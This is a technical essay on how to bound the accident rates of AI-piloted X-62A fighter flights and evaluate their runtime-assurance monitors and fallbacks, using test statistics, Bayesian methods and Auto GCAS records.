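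The type of error matters as well as the number. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyzes a self-driving car with the same arrangement of learned controller, monitor and fallback. In its illustrative log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, misses two dangerous situations and intervenes twice unnecessarily. The misses raise $q$, while the unnecessary interventions can raise $f$. A log that recorded only "four errors" would not separate the two types. The paper shows that such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when the analyst tries to use it cautiously.

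### The zero-failure bound

Suppose accidents happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, independently of one another. The chance of flying $n$ hours without one is then

$$P(\text{no accident in } n \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The higher the rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

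For the 17 hours that Lockheed Martin reported, the limit is 3/17, or about 0.18 accidents per hour, which is about one accident every five and a half hours. If the agents were in command for only half of that time, the limit doubles to about 0.35.

The limit means that a system with an accident rate above 0.18 per hour would have had at least a 95% chance of an accident in 17 hours. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this kind of confidence measures how severely a test would have challenged an unsafe system. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.18. The limit is also not an estimate of the accident rate, which is probably far lower.

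Counting inputs instead of hours does not lower the limit on the failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the input rate of a digital flight-control system as about 10 per second or faster. At 10 per second, 17 hours contain 612,000 inputs, and the limit becomes about 5 failures per million inputs. At 36,000 inputs per hour, that is still 0.18 failures per hour.

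### How far 17 hours is from a useful target

Three serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours is a reasonable round target for a fighter because it is close to the F-16's long-run average for Class A mishaps, the US military's category for accidents that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or cause damage in the millions of dollars. The F-16's current rate may well be lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that the Air Force as a whole had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025, and that preliminary figures to late May 2026 showed its lowest rate of the decade. A formal comparison should use the latest F-16 rate from the Air Force Safety Center, because a rate half the round target would double the accident-free hours needed.

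Civil aviation is much stricter. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US guidance on system safety for large airliners, sets the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition at "on the order of" one in a billion per flight hour or less. Such a condition would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the airplane. The limit applies to each condition, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the usual calculation divides a target of one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together by the perhaps 100 conditions that could cause one on a large aircraft.

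The airliner standard is a useful reference for anyone extending the argument from fighters to passenger aircraft, although the X-62A does not have to meet it.

| Target accident rate | Accident-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Multiple of 17 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per 100,000 hours (fighter) | 100,000 | About 5,900 |
| 1 per 10 million hours (all systems of an airliner) | 30 million | About 1.8 million |
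| 1 per billion hours (one catastrophic condition) | 3 billion | About 176 million |

A single aircraft flying around the clock would take more than 11 years to reach 100,000 hours and about 340,000 years to reach 3 billion. All the X-62A flights reported so far fall far short of either total. Published counts add up to between 36 and 47 flights, which would amount to 51 to 67 hours if they averaged 85 minutes like those of December 2022. The limit would then be about 0.05 per hour.

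These are also the most favorable cases because they assume no accidents. After one accident, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and demonstrating the fighter target takes about 158,000 hours. A system that just met that target would average three accidents in the 100,000-hour test and have a 5% chance of having none. It must be much safer than the target to have a good chance of passing. At a tenth of the target accident rate, it would pass about three times in four.

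### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of a constant accident rate is the easiest to doubt, because an hour spent crossing the test range is less dangerous than an hour of nose-to-nose passes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at takeoff and landing, which human pilots may have flown in the X-62A tests. If the rate varies, the calculation still limits the average rate for the mix of flying the team did, but it gives a much weaker limit for any one kind of flying. If close passes took up one of the 17 hours, the limit for close passes would be three accidents per hour.

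Flight hours are not independent when a team repeats the same tests. Test points often start from similar conditions, and the same software will usually do the same thing in nearly the same situation. If the team had flown the same tests three times to reach 17 hours, and the repeats revealed nothing new, the total would count as less than six hours and the limit would rise to about 0.5 per hour.

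Statisticians can allow for this problem by including the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation, as Salako and Zhao (2022) do in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that, surprisingly, once an assessor of self-driving cars allows for correlated tests, a record that includes some failures can let confidence in a safety limit grow toward certainty. The likely reason is that a record without failures could come from either a safe vehicle or tests that repeat the same easy conditions, and a few scattered failures make the second explanation less likely.

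The remaining assumption is that the software stays the same while the hours accumulate, and the X-62A flights violated it. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily, updating the flight control laws overnight and reprogramming the aircraft to fly the next morning. The software flown on a given day may therefore have had no earlier flight hours.

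Several developers also shared the hours. If the four ACE agents had split the 17 hours evenly, each would have had 4.25 hours and a limit of about 0.7 accidents per hour. The actual limit would be higher, because AACO's agents also flew some of those hours. If each of the 12 flights had used a different version, each version would have had about 85 minutes and a limit of 2.1 per hour. The pooled limit of 0.18 still applies to the hour-weighted average across all versions, but an air force would put one version into service, most likely a recent one with few hours.

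### Why testing and fixing does not close the gap

A team that fixed problems as it went can argue that the latest version should be safer than the average. To support this argument, engineers use a reliability growth model, which fits a trend to the failures found so far and predicts the failure rate of the corrected program.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They extended the trend to an aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour mission. Meeting it would have required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. If the finished program were tested directly, the expected wait for one failure would be about 1.1 million years with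 a single copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults improves reliability more slowly over time because the frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that in a command and control system whose testers kept fixing faults, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

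Growth models usually assume that every fix works, or at least that bad fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini object that for safety-critical software the harm from one bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterward. The objection is stronger for a learned controller because retraining can change a network's behavior in situations unrelated to the original problem, whereas a programmer who corrects one rule can often tell which other rules depend on it.

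Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record is worth to someone with no other information. Under their model of complete ignorance, the chance of flying another $t$ hours without failure after $t_0$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 17 accident-free hours, the chance of another 17 is therefore 50%. The chance is about 15% for another 100 hours and less than 2% for another 1,000.

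Both papers mainly address extremely demanding targets, so they do not rule out testing for a fighter. Butler and Finelli classify failure rates between one per 1,000 hours and one per 10 million hours as "moderate reliability", and three accidents per 100,000 hours falls within that range. If the six VENOM F-16s each flew 250 hours a year under one frozen version, they would need 67 years to reach 100,000 hours, while a hundred such aircraft would need four years.

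### Adding prior evidence

Assessors of the X-62A have evidence beyond its flight hours. Engineers have simulated the controllers, analyzed the monitor, and have used the same trip system for decades. Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine this evidence with flight hours. Before the flights, the assessor states a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible accident rate, and then updates it with the results.

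Few people can justify a complete prior distribution, and when there are almost no failures to learn from, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version developed by Zhao and colleagues, this is a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the accident rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$", where $\varepsilon$ is the engineers' goal. The method then searches all the priors that fit the statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

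Suppose the claim is that the accident rate is no higher than $p$, which is less strict than $\varepsilon$. For a clean record, the worst prior puts all the assessor's confidence $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and all the doubt just above $p$, where an unsafe system is hardest to detect. After $n$ clean hours, the confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

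Zhao and colleagues applied this formula to self-driving cars, asking how many miles without a death would show that the cars were as safe as human drivers. The engineers' goal was to make the cars 100 times safer than human drivers. The right-hand column below applies the same formula to the fighter target, with a goal 100 times better than three accidents per 100,000 hours.

| Starting point | Miles without a death, self-driving cars | Accident-free hours, fighter target |
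|---|---|---|
| Classical calculation, no prior evidence | 275 million | 100,000 |
| 90% confident that the goal has been met | 69 million | About 25,000 |
| 10% confident that the goal has been met | 476 million | About 173,000 |

Compared with the classical calculation, strong prior evidence therefore cuts the required flying to a quarter, and weak prior evidence increases it. The seventeen accident-free hours in the existing record would raise an assessor's confidence that the fighter target is met only from 90% to about 90.005%.

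The argument depends on whether anyone can justify 90% prior confidence. Runtime assurance helps, because engineers can verify a simple monitor by conventional means, and Zhao and colleagues name such safety subsystems as a source of prior confidence. But the 90% has to apply to the whole accident rate. A proof about the monitor lowers only $q$, and only for the situations the proof covers. It provides little evidence about $u$, the accidents that the monitor was not built to prevent. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in general that developers could justify very strong prior beliefs, since few development methods have a long enough record of success.

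Civil aircraft regulators also rely on more than accident-free hours. Because exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, the FAA guidance allows applicants to use "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation. Under the guidance, numerical probabilities supplement engineering judgment. Development assurance is workable for conventional software, but much of it consists of checking a design against its requirements, which is hard for a neural network.

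### Pooling hours across versions

The best argument for adding up hours from different versions of a learned controller is that they share the same monitor and fallback. If those catch nearly everything that goes wrong, the accident rate depends mainly on them, not on the controller. On the X-62A, all the agents flew under much the same safety trips. Zhao and colleagues make this argument for self-driving cars, but they call it a first approximation because changing the controller changes the set of failures that the safety subsystem has to handle.

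In the risk equation, an unchanged monitor and fallback can keep $q$ steady only if the demands stay similar. The demand rate $d$ depends heavily on the controller. If a new version causes ten times as many demands and $q$ stays the same, the accident rate from failed rescues rises tenfold, even with the same monitor. A new version may also crash in a way that the monitor does not cover.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same software version. It says that reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learned component is probably infeasible because engineers cannot explain the component's behavior well enough. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can make some use of data from earlier versions by stating how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one.

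Zhao and colleagues also worked through this case, using an old version that has already driven the 69 million miles needed to support the claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

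The surprising last figure follows from the method's worst-case prior, which places the 20% doubt on the possibility that the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. Clean miles from the old version fit that possibility very well, so they cannot reduce the doubt, and beyond a certain point more of them increase it. The new version also has no prior evidence of its own in this example, so the assessor's confidence in it comes entirely from the comparison.

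Further studies of the method point the same way:

- Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth about 120 clean summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. They list retraining among the changes that raise the same problem but leave software changes to future work.
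- Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined the common shortcut of using what is known about the old system as the prior for the new one. They found the shortcut optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better.

A few past successes by the developer would probably not give an assessor the necessary confidence. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If five earlier agents had all been safe enough, the figure for the sixth would be 6/7, or about 86%. In the self-driving example, that is much closer to the 80% at which the old miles were a burden than to the certainty at which they counted in full.

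Pooling is therefore reasonable for a claim about how safely the X-62A program has flown its agents on average, with all of its protections in place, but it doesn't support a claim about the newest agent well. The case for pooling would be stronger if an evaluator showed that demands were of the same kinds and about as frequent from version to version.

### What the flights were for

The limit of 0.18 accidents per hour is not a criticism of the test teams, because nobody flew these aircraft to measure an accident rate. An AACO official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team needed to fly its agents to check the difference between the simulator and live flight. Seventeen hours can be plenty for that purpose, because a single flight may reveal that the simulator is wrong.

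Seventeen hours without an accident are weak evidence that the AI flies as safely as a human pilot. Flying magazine reported DARPA's statement that the AI never violated the training rules that protect human pilots, and concluded that "it flew just as safely as a human pilot." At three serious accidents per 100,000 hours, F-16s with human pilots would complete 17 hours without one 99.95% of the time. A controller with 100 times that accident rate would still do so 95% of the time, and one with 1,000 times the rate about 60% of the time.

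DARPA's statement about the training rules is more informative than the absence of accidents. Pilots break training rules far more often than they crash, so a short program has a fair chance of revealing a controller that breaks them regularly. To calculate a violation rate, an evaluator would need to know how many times the agents could have broken a rule, and the article does not give that number.

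## Test the fallback by how often it has been made to work

To limit $q$, the chance in the risk equation that the monitor and fallback fail on a demand, an evaluator has to count demands instead of hours. If the protection faces $k$ demands and fails each one independently with chance $q$, then

$$P(\text{no failure in } k \text{ demands})=(1-q)^k$$

If the fallback has faced no demands, $k$ is zero and this chance is 1 for every value of $q$, so a perfect fallback and one that never works would produce the same record.

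Assuming that some demands went unlogged doesn't help much. The X-62A's 17 hours limit $d\,q$, the rate of failed rescues, only to 0.18 per hour. If the agents had needed rescuing once every 10 hours, $q$ would have to be below 1.8, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The limit per demand

The 95% upper limit on $q$ follows in the same way as the limit for flight hours:

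$$(1-q)^k=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/k}\approx\frac{3}{k}$$

The approximation is good once $k$ is larger than about 30.

| Successful demands, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The row for 14 describes the Guardrails flights on the X-62A if each of the 14 successful test points counts as one demand. Supporting a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successes.

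Testers can create these demands deliberately, by diving an aircraft at a mountain or feeding bad commands to the monitor, and repeat them a few minutes later. At 10 demands an hour, 3,000 demands would take 300 flight hours, far fewer than the 100,000 accident-free hours that the fighter target requires. The 300 hours would support a claim only about $q$, not about the whole accident rate.

The formula assumes that the demands are independent and resemble those the fallback will face in use. Deliberate tests rarely meet either condition fully.

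### The Auto GCAS test dives

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is runtime assurance for a human pilot. An onboard computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery immediately. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) divides that path into a short delay, the recovery maneuver and the climb that follows. The computer compares the path with a profile of the highest ground ahead, which it builds from a digital terrain map. As soon as the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). The system then returns control to the pilot.

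Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' three priorities for Auto GCAS in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a system that often interrupted low-level flying or close formation would be of little use to a fighter squadron. Auto GCAS therefore activates only at almost the last moment, which keeps false activations rare but leaves little room for a late or weak recovery.

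The Air Force and NASA tested whether the system could recover reliably with so little room. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010), the program made 103 flights lasting over 141 hours, with more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, or about one every five minutes. Counted only as accident-free flight time, 141 hours would be enough to put the accident rate below about 2% per hour, but no lower.

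Shapiro gives the exact number as 1,670 automatic recoveries "without a single failure." If that record is accurate, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.18% per recovery, or about one in 560. With the rounder figure of 1,600, the limit is 0.19%.

Shapiro does not define a failure, however. A recovery could avoid the ground and still be unsatisfactory because it began late, pulled harder than a pilot can tolerate or left less clearance than planned. The Air Force's summaries of the program do not count such recoveries separately. The crews' ratings should exist, since the sample run card in Skoog's slides ends with an instruction to rate the recovery. If crews had rated 10 of the 1,670 recoveries unsatisfactory, the upper limit on the probability of an unsatisfactory recovery would be about 1%, more than five times the limit for zero failures.

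The total is also uncertain. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries for the same 2010 project. If the extra recoveries all succeeded, they would barely change the limit, but Shapiro's statement about failures covers only the 1,670.

### Why a test dive differs from an emergency

Skoog's test plan covered speeds from 200 knots up to the aircraft's maximum, dives as steep as 90 degrees, upright and inverted flight, different loads under the wings, and both smooth and mountainous terrain. The final flight included dives modeled on typical F-16 accidents. Because the tests went well beyond easy cases, they are good evidence that the prediction and the recovery maneuver work across most of the flight envelope.

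But the plan also had to keep the crew alive, so the team would simulate every run before flying it. Skoog measured the safety margin as "available reaction time", the time left before a recovery would come too late. The first runs were to have at least 4 seconds. For selected runs that imitated accidents, the team would then reduce the margin to 3, 2 and then a minimum of 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable.

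Before each run, the crew confirmed that Auto GCAS was active. During the run, the control room monitored altitude, dive angle, bank, airspeed and system state, and could call an abort. If it did so before the automatic recovery began, the pilot triggered a recovery and flew the aircraft out by hand. Such a run would not appear among the 1,670 automatic recoveries, even if the control room called the abort because the system was about to act too late.

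An evaluator therefore needs the number of attempts as well as the number of recoveries. Both are available for a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft. FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reports 343 successful simulated collision runs from 586 attempts, using a standard F-16, VISTA and a virtual third aircraft. The other 243 attempts could have been failed rescues, runs in which the aircraft never reached the right starting positions, or a mixture. If all were failed rescues, the system failed 41% of the time. If none were, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.9%. An evaluator would need the reason for each unsuccessful attempt to tell which figure is closer.

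Repeated runs at the same peak weaken the 0.18% limit, just as repeated tests weaken a limit based on flight hours. If the 1,670 recoveries had covered only 100 different situations, the limit would be 3%.

The limit also applies only to the version that the team tested. According to Edwards, engineers later adjusted the trajectory predictions, automatic recoveries and altitude buffers to protect more of the envelope and reduce false trips. These were minor changes to conventional software, so engineers could analyze their effects, but the 1,670 recoveries did not directly test the system in today's F-16s.

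The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The 98% is plausibly an estimate of how many past accidents the system would have covered, so the remaining 2% would be emergencies of a kind it can't handle. The figure is sometimes confused with the test result, but it can't be the success rate of the test recoveries, because a system that failed 2% of the time would have almost no chance (about two in a million billion) of completing 1,670 recoveries without a failure.

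### Saves in service

Since 2014, Auto GCAS has also operated in real emergencies, which nobody chose in advance. The latest public count, from December 2, 2026, is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. It comes from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a Russian-language story about Israel's plan to install the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals.

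In one of the clearest saves, on May 5, 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over 3 miles to less than 4,400 feet. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. The student woke during the recovery and pulled up as well. His instructor, watching from another jet, could not tell at first whether the student or the software had recovered the aircraft. The cockpit recording later showed that the system had engaged while the student was unconscious.

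Other cases are harder to classify. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* reported that the Air Force Safety Center counted three F-22 incidents as saves, whereas Lockheed Martin, following a Defense Department safety office's analysis, counted only one. In a 2016 incident that the Safety Center included, Auto GCAS sounded an alert and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft without automatic help. The Safety Center reasoned that without the warning the pilot would probably have descended below the set minimum altitude or hit the water. This may well be right, but the incident is evidence only about the monitor and the pilot, because the automatic recovery did not activate.

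Such differences may explain why the totals do not form a consistent series. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (April 2022) already counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An evaluator comparing totals from different organizations could mistake a change of counting rule for a new save, or miss a real save.

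No count of saves, however accurate, gives a success rate. The rate is

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{\text{saves}}{\text{saves}+\text{failed demands}}$$

The published counts include only saves, so they can't establish the fallback's success rate. Twelve saves would mean an observed success rate of 100% if there were no failed demands, 80% if there were three, and 50% if there were 12. With no failed demands, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 22%.

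To find the cases in which the protection was needed and failed, an evaluator would have to read the accident reports for every equipped aircraft that hit the ground. The count should include crashes in which a pilot had switched the protection off or overridden it, or a fault had disabled it. A manufacturer judging its software might reasonably leave some of these out, but they are failures for anyone who wants to know how often the protection works when an aircraft needs it.

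Auto GCAS was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the program stopped, partly because of a study of crashes caused by disorientation. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the program in 2003, told Shapiro that the study "did not have denominators and was not usable." Mapes checked the accident reports and obtained the matching flying hours. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft were caused by pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, rather than by combat or mechanical failure. The Air Force then approved the system for some of its fighters.

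Comparing ground collisions per flying hour for F-16s with and without the system could show how much it helps, without anyone having to judge each save. Popular Science reports that around two-thirds of F-16s had it in 2022, so there were enough of both for a comparison, although the older aircraft without it may have flown different missions.

### The May 2023 crash and shared causes of failure

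On May 6, 2023, an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea into rain and thick cloud. Investigators found that part of its electrical system failed eleven seconds after takeoff (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Report*, 2024). Within 30 seconds, the aircraft lost its inertial navigation system, the lines on the head-up display that show pitch and bank, its radio communication and Auto GCAS, and no warning messages appeared.

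The pilot noticed that the main display was wrong and found the horizon by eye through a brief gap in the clouds. Back in cloud, the pilot tried the backup attitude indicator, but it was inaccurate too. When the aircraft came out below the cloud, it was too low and too steep to recover. The pilot ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after takeoff, and survived, but the aircraft was destroyed.

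The electrical fault left a disoriented pilot close to the ground, the kind of emergency Auto GCAS is meant to handle, and it also disabled Auto GCAS. Engineers usually call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables two protections, or creates the need for a protection and also disables it.

It's uncertain whether a working Auto GCAS would have saved this aircraft. The investigators blamed the weather and the power failure's effect on the instruments, and concluded that the crash might have been avoided if either had been absent. The crash still counts as a failed demand, because a demand counts whether or not the protection can respond. If it were the only failure against 12 saved F-16s, the system would have succeeded in 12 of 13 demands, and the 95% upper limit on its probability of failure per demand would be about 32%.

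A shared cause puts a floor under $q$ that ordinary testing cannot lower. Suppose a share $s$ of all demands comes from faults that also disable the protection, and the protection fails on the remaining demands with chance $q_0$. Then

$$q=(1-s)\,q_0+s$$

If $q_0$ is 0.18%, the limit from the test dives, and one demand in 100 has a shared cause, then $q$ is about 1.2%. Another 10,000 test dives could lower the limit on $q_0$, but $q$ would still be at least 1%. The Auto GCAS crews checked that the system was active before each dive, so the dives could measure $q_0$ but not $s$.

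The same problem affects designs with several layers of protection. If two layers each fail independently on one demand in 100, both fail on one in 10,000. If a shared fault also disables both on one demand in 1,000, both fail on about one in 900. About 90% of those failures come from the shared fault, so improving either layer barely helps.

An evaluator should trace what the learned controller, monitor and fallback have in common. They may share electrical power, computers and sensors. If all three read the same faulty airspeed sensor, the controller can issue a dangerous command that the monitor classifies as safe. Engineers may also have used one aerodynamic model both to train the controller and to design the monitor. An error in the model would then cause errors in both, even if all the hardware worked properly.

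A safety pilot who can see the horizon is independent of most of these faults, which is one reason the human fallback is so valuable in tests. The plan that Hobbs and colleagues analyzed allows flights only between dawn and dusk. The Korean crash shows that a pilot loses much of this independence in cloud.

### From human pilots to learned controllers

Auto GCAS protects aircraft that humans fly. None of its test recoveries or saves involved a learned controller, so they can support claims about a learned controller only by analogy.

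The physical part of the analogy is strong because, from a given speed, altitude and attitude, a roll and a 5-g pull take the aircraft along much the same path regardless of who or what put it there. Terrain maps and trajectory predictions don't depend on the controller either. The test dives are therefore reasonable evidence that the same recovery would work after a learned controller's mistake, if the mistake leaves the aircraft in a state the tests covered. But the missile-evading agent's negative-g dive shows that, with a learned controller, a recovery may have to begin from a state pilots seldom reach.

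The rate of demands is unlikely to carry over from human pilots to learned controllers. Suppose 600 F-16s have each flown 250 hours a year for 12 years, with 12 saves in total. That is one save per 150,000 hours. If the protection failed on 1% of demands, there would be one accident per 15 million hours. With the same protection, a learned controller that needed rescuing every 10 hours would have one accident per 1,000 hours. So a fallback can have an excellent record with human pilots and still be inadequate for an immature learned controller.

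Human pilots also contribute to the rescue. The Arizona student woke up and added to the pull, and the F-22 pilot in 2016 needed only an alert. A learned controller responds to an alert only if engineers have built it to do so. After a recovery, Auto GCAS returns control to a pilot who has usually regained consciousness or noticed the mistake. A frozen network is unchanged by the event and may well command another dive if the aircraft returns to a similar state. The test dives ended with an alert crew taking over, so they provide no evidence about repeated trips caused by the same controller.

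### A deliberately defective controller

Tests that use bad commands to trigger the monitor more closely resemble the case of a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues' plan for a formation-flying network includes separate tests of the collision-avoidance and geofence protection, in which a scripted controller replaces the network. Engineers know exactly what the script will command, so they can send the aircraft toward a boundary at a chosen speed and angle and repeat the run after any change.

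Engineers at Collins Aerospace also used networks that they had trained badly on purpose. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration in which a network estimated the position of the runway's centerline from camera images. The team trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. When the aircraft was about to stray too far from the centerline, the monitor sent a command to slow down or stop.

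To guard against failures with a shared cause, the taxiing design also had separate monitors based on GPS, conventional computer vision and inertial sensors, and it continually selected the one with the highest confidence. The monitors were not fully independent, because the vision monitor could reset the GPS monitor's position and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate of the other two. An error could therefore pass from one monitor to another.

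Boeing and Collins then applied runtime assurance to a harder task, avoiding other aircraft in flight, under a DARPA program called Assured Autonomy. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a small neural network trained to steer around one other aircraft, the intruder, and return to the original route. The team trained it on about a million encounters in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. They made the simulated aircraft less agile than the real one, a Cessna 208 Caravan, so the real aircraft could follow any path the network proposed.

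Connecting the network directly to the vehicle controller was unreliable and caused oscillations, so the software instead used the network to generate a path of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for the existing controller to follow. This also made the protection simpler, because a monitor can check a complete plan before the aircraft starts to fly it.

In Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the protected system works as follows:

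1. An alert warns of a possible conflict with an intruder.
2. The learned planner and a backup planner each propose an avoidance plan.
3. The runtime assurance software predicts where the intruder will go, and where the aircraft would go under each plan.
4. It assesses whether each plan keeps the two aircraft far enough apart, and selects the one to fly.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions, the learned planner avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues considered the 2% failure rate too high for the planner to work alone and called for a safety layer on top. The test conditions also made the task easier, because the simulation gave the planner exact positions and the single intruder never changed its intent or reacted.

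The 98% result is for the learned planner alone, before the backup planner intervenes. It implies more than 200 failed encounters, which would be useful tests of the backup. If the backup were tried on 200 of them and resolved them all, the upper limit on its failure rate in such cases would be 1.5%. It might do much worse, because most of the failures began with the aircraft so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Starting too close defeats the learned planner and may defeat the backup too, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate how often both fail.

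The team also analyzed the network mathematically with Marabou, a program that can check a neural network's output over a whole range of inputs. Cofer reports that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction when the two were within 2,750 meters. The analysis also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended. Behavior like that is easy to miss in a success rate averaged over 10,000 random encounters.

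The flights took place in 2021 at Grant County International Airport near Moses Lake, Washington. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper. Cofer lists runtime assurance scenarios with various encounter geometries, a moving patch of bad weather and an "intentionally defective" network, but does not specify which the Caravan flew.

| Evidence | How the team obtained it | Result |
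|---|---|---|
| Learned planner in random encounters | Simulation | 98% success in over 10,000 cases |
| Behavior of the network over ranges of inputs | Mathematical analysis | One expected behavior confirmed, one unintended behavior found |
| Learned planner on the Caravan | Flight, 2021 | Completed a live demonstration; encounters and successes — |
| Monitor with a defective network | — (simulation or flight not specified) | Switches to the backup planner — |

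Neither Osipychev and colleagues nor Cofer's slides report how many encounters were flown or how many times the system switched to the backup planner. The 2022 flight-test paper by Cofer and colleagues is the place to look for both counts. An evaluator needs them separately for the normal and the defective network before calculating a limit per demand from the flights. The 10,000 simulated encounters can't replace these counts because the simulations tested neither the monitor nor the backup.

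Even a full set of counts would not show whether the defects were realistic. A network trained without examples of afternoon shadows may fail early and obviously, which makes the failure easy for the monitor to catch. A well-trained network is more likely to fail rarely, in a narrow set of conditions, and perhaps only once the aircraft is close to a limit. The failure to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at minimum distance is an error of this kind. It would test the monitor better than an obvious fault because it came from ordinary training.

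## Deal with trip counts that were never published

No public paper or test report appears to give the number of automatic trips during the X-62A's AI flights, so an evaluator has to start from what officials have said about the pilots.

### What the "safety switch" statement covers

Kohler wrote in the April 2024 announcement from Edwards Air Force Base that the pilots aboard never needed the safety switch, which manually disengages the AI, during the dogfights. By this account, there were zero pilot takeovers in that part of the program.

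The officials' statement doesn't show how many automatic trips occurred, because a trip disengages the agent without the switch. They could truthfully have said the same thing after no trips or after 50.

The crew may also have stopped some fights under the test rules. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives two of the "knock-it-off" criteria for the flights, which required the aircraft to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. A crew that ended an engagement under these rules might regard that as normal procedure rather than as having to use the safety switch. The closest reported pass was 2,000 feet, so the separation rule probably never stopped a dogfight. Officials have released no similar figure for altitude. Shield AI calls "near-zero safety violations" a top priority, but that wording does not rule out a few violations.

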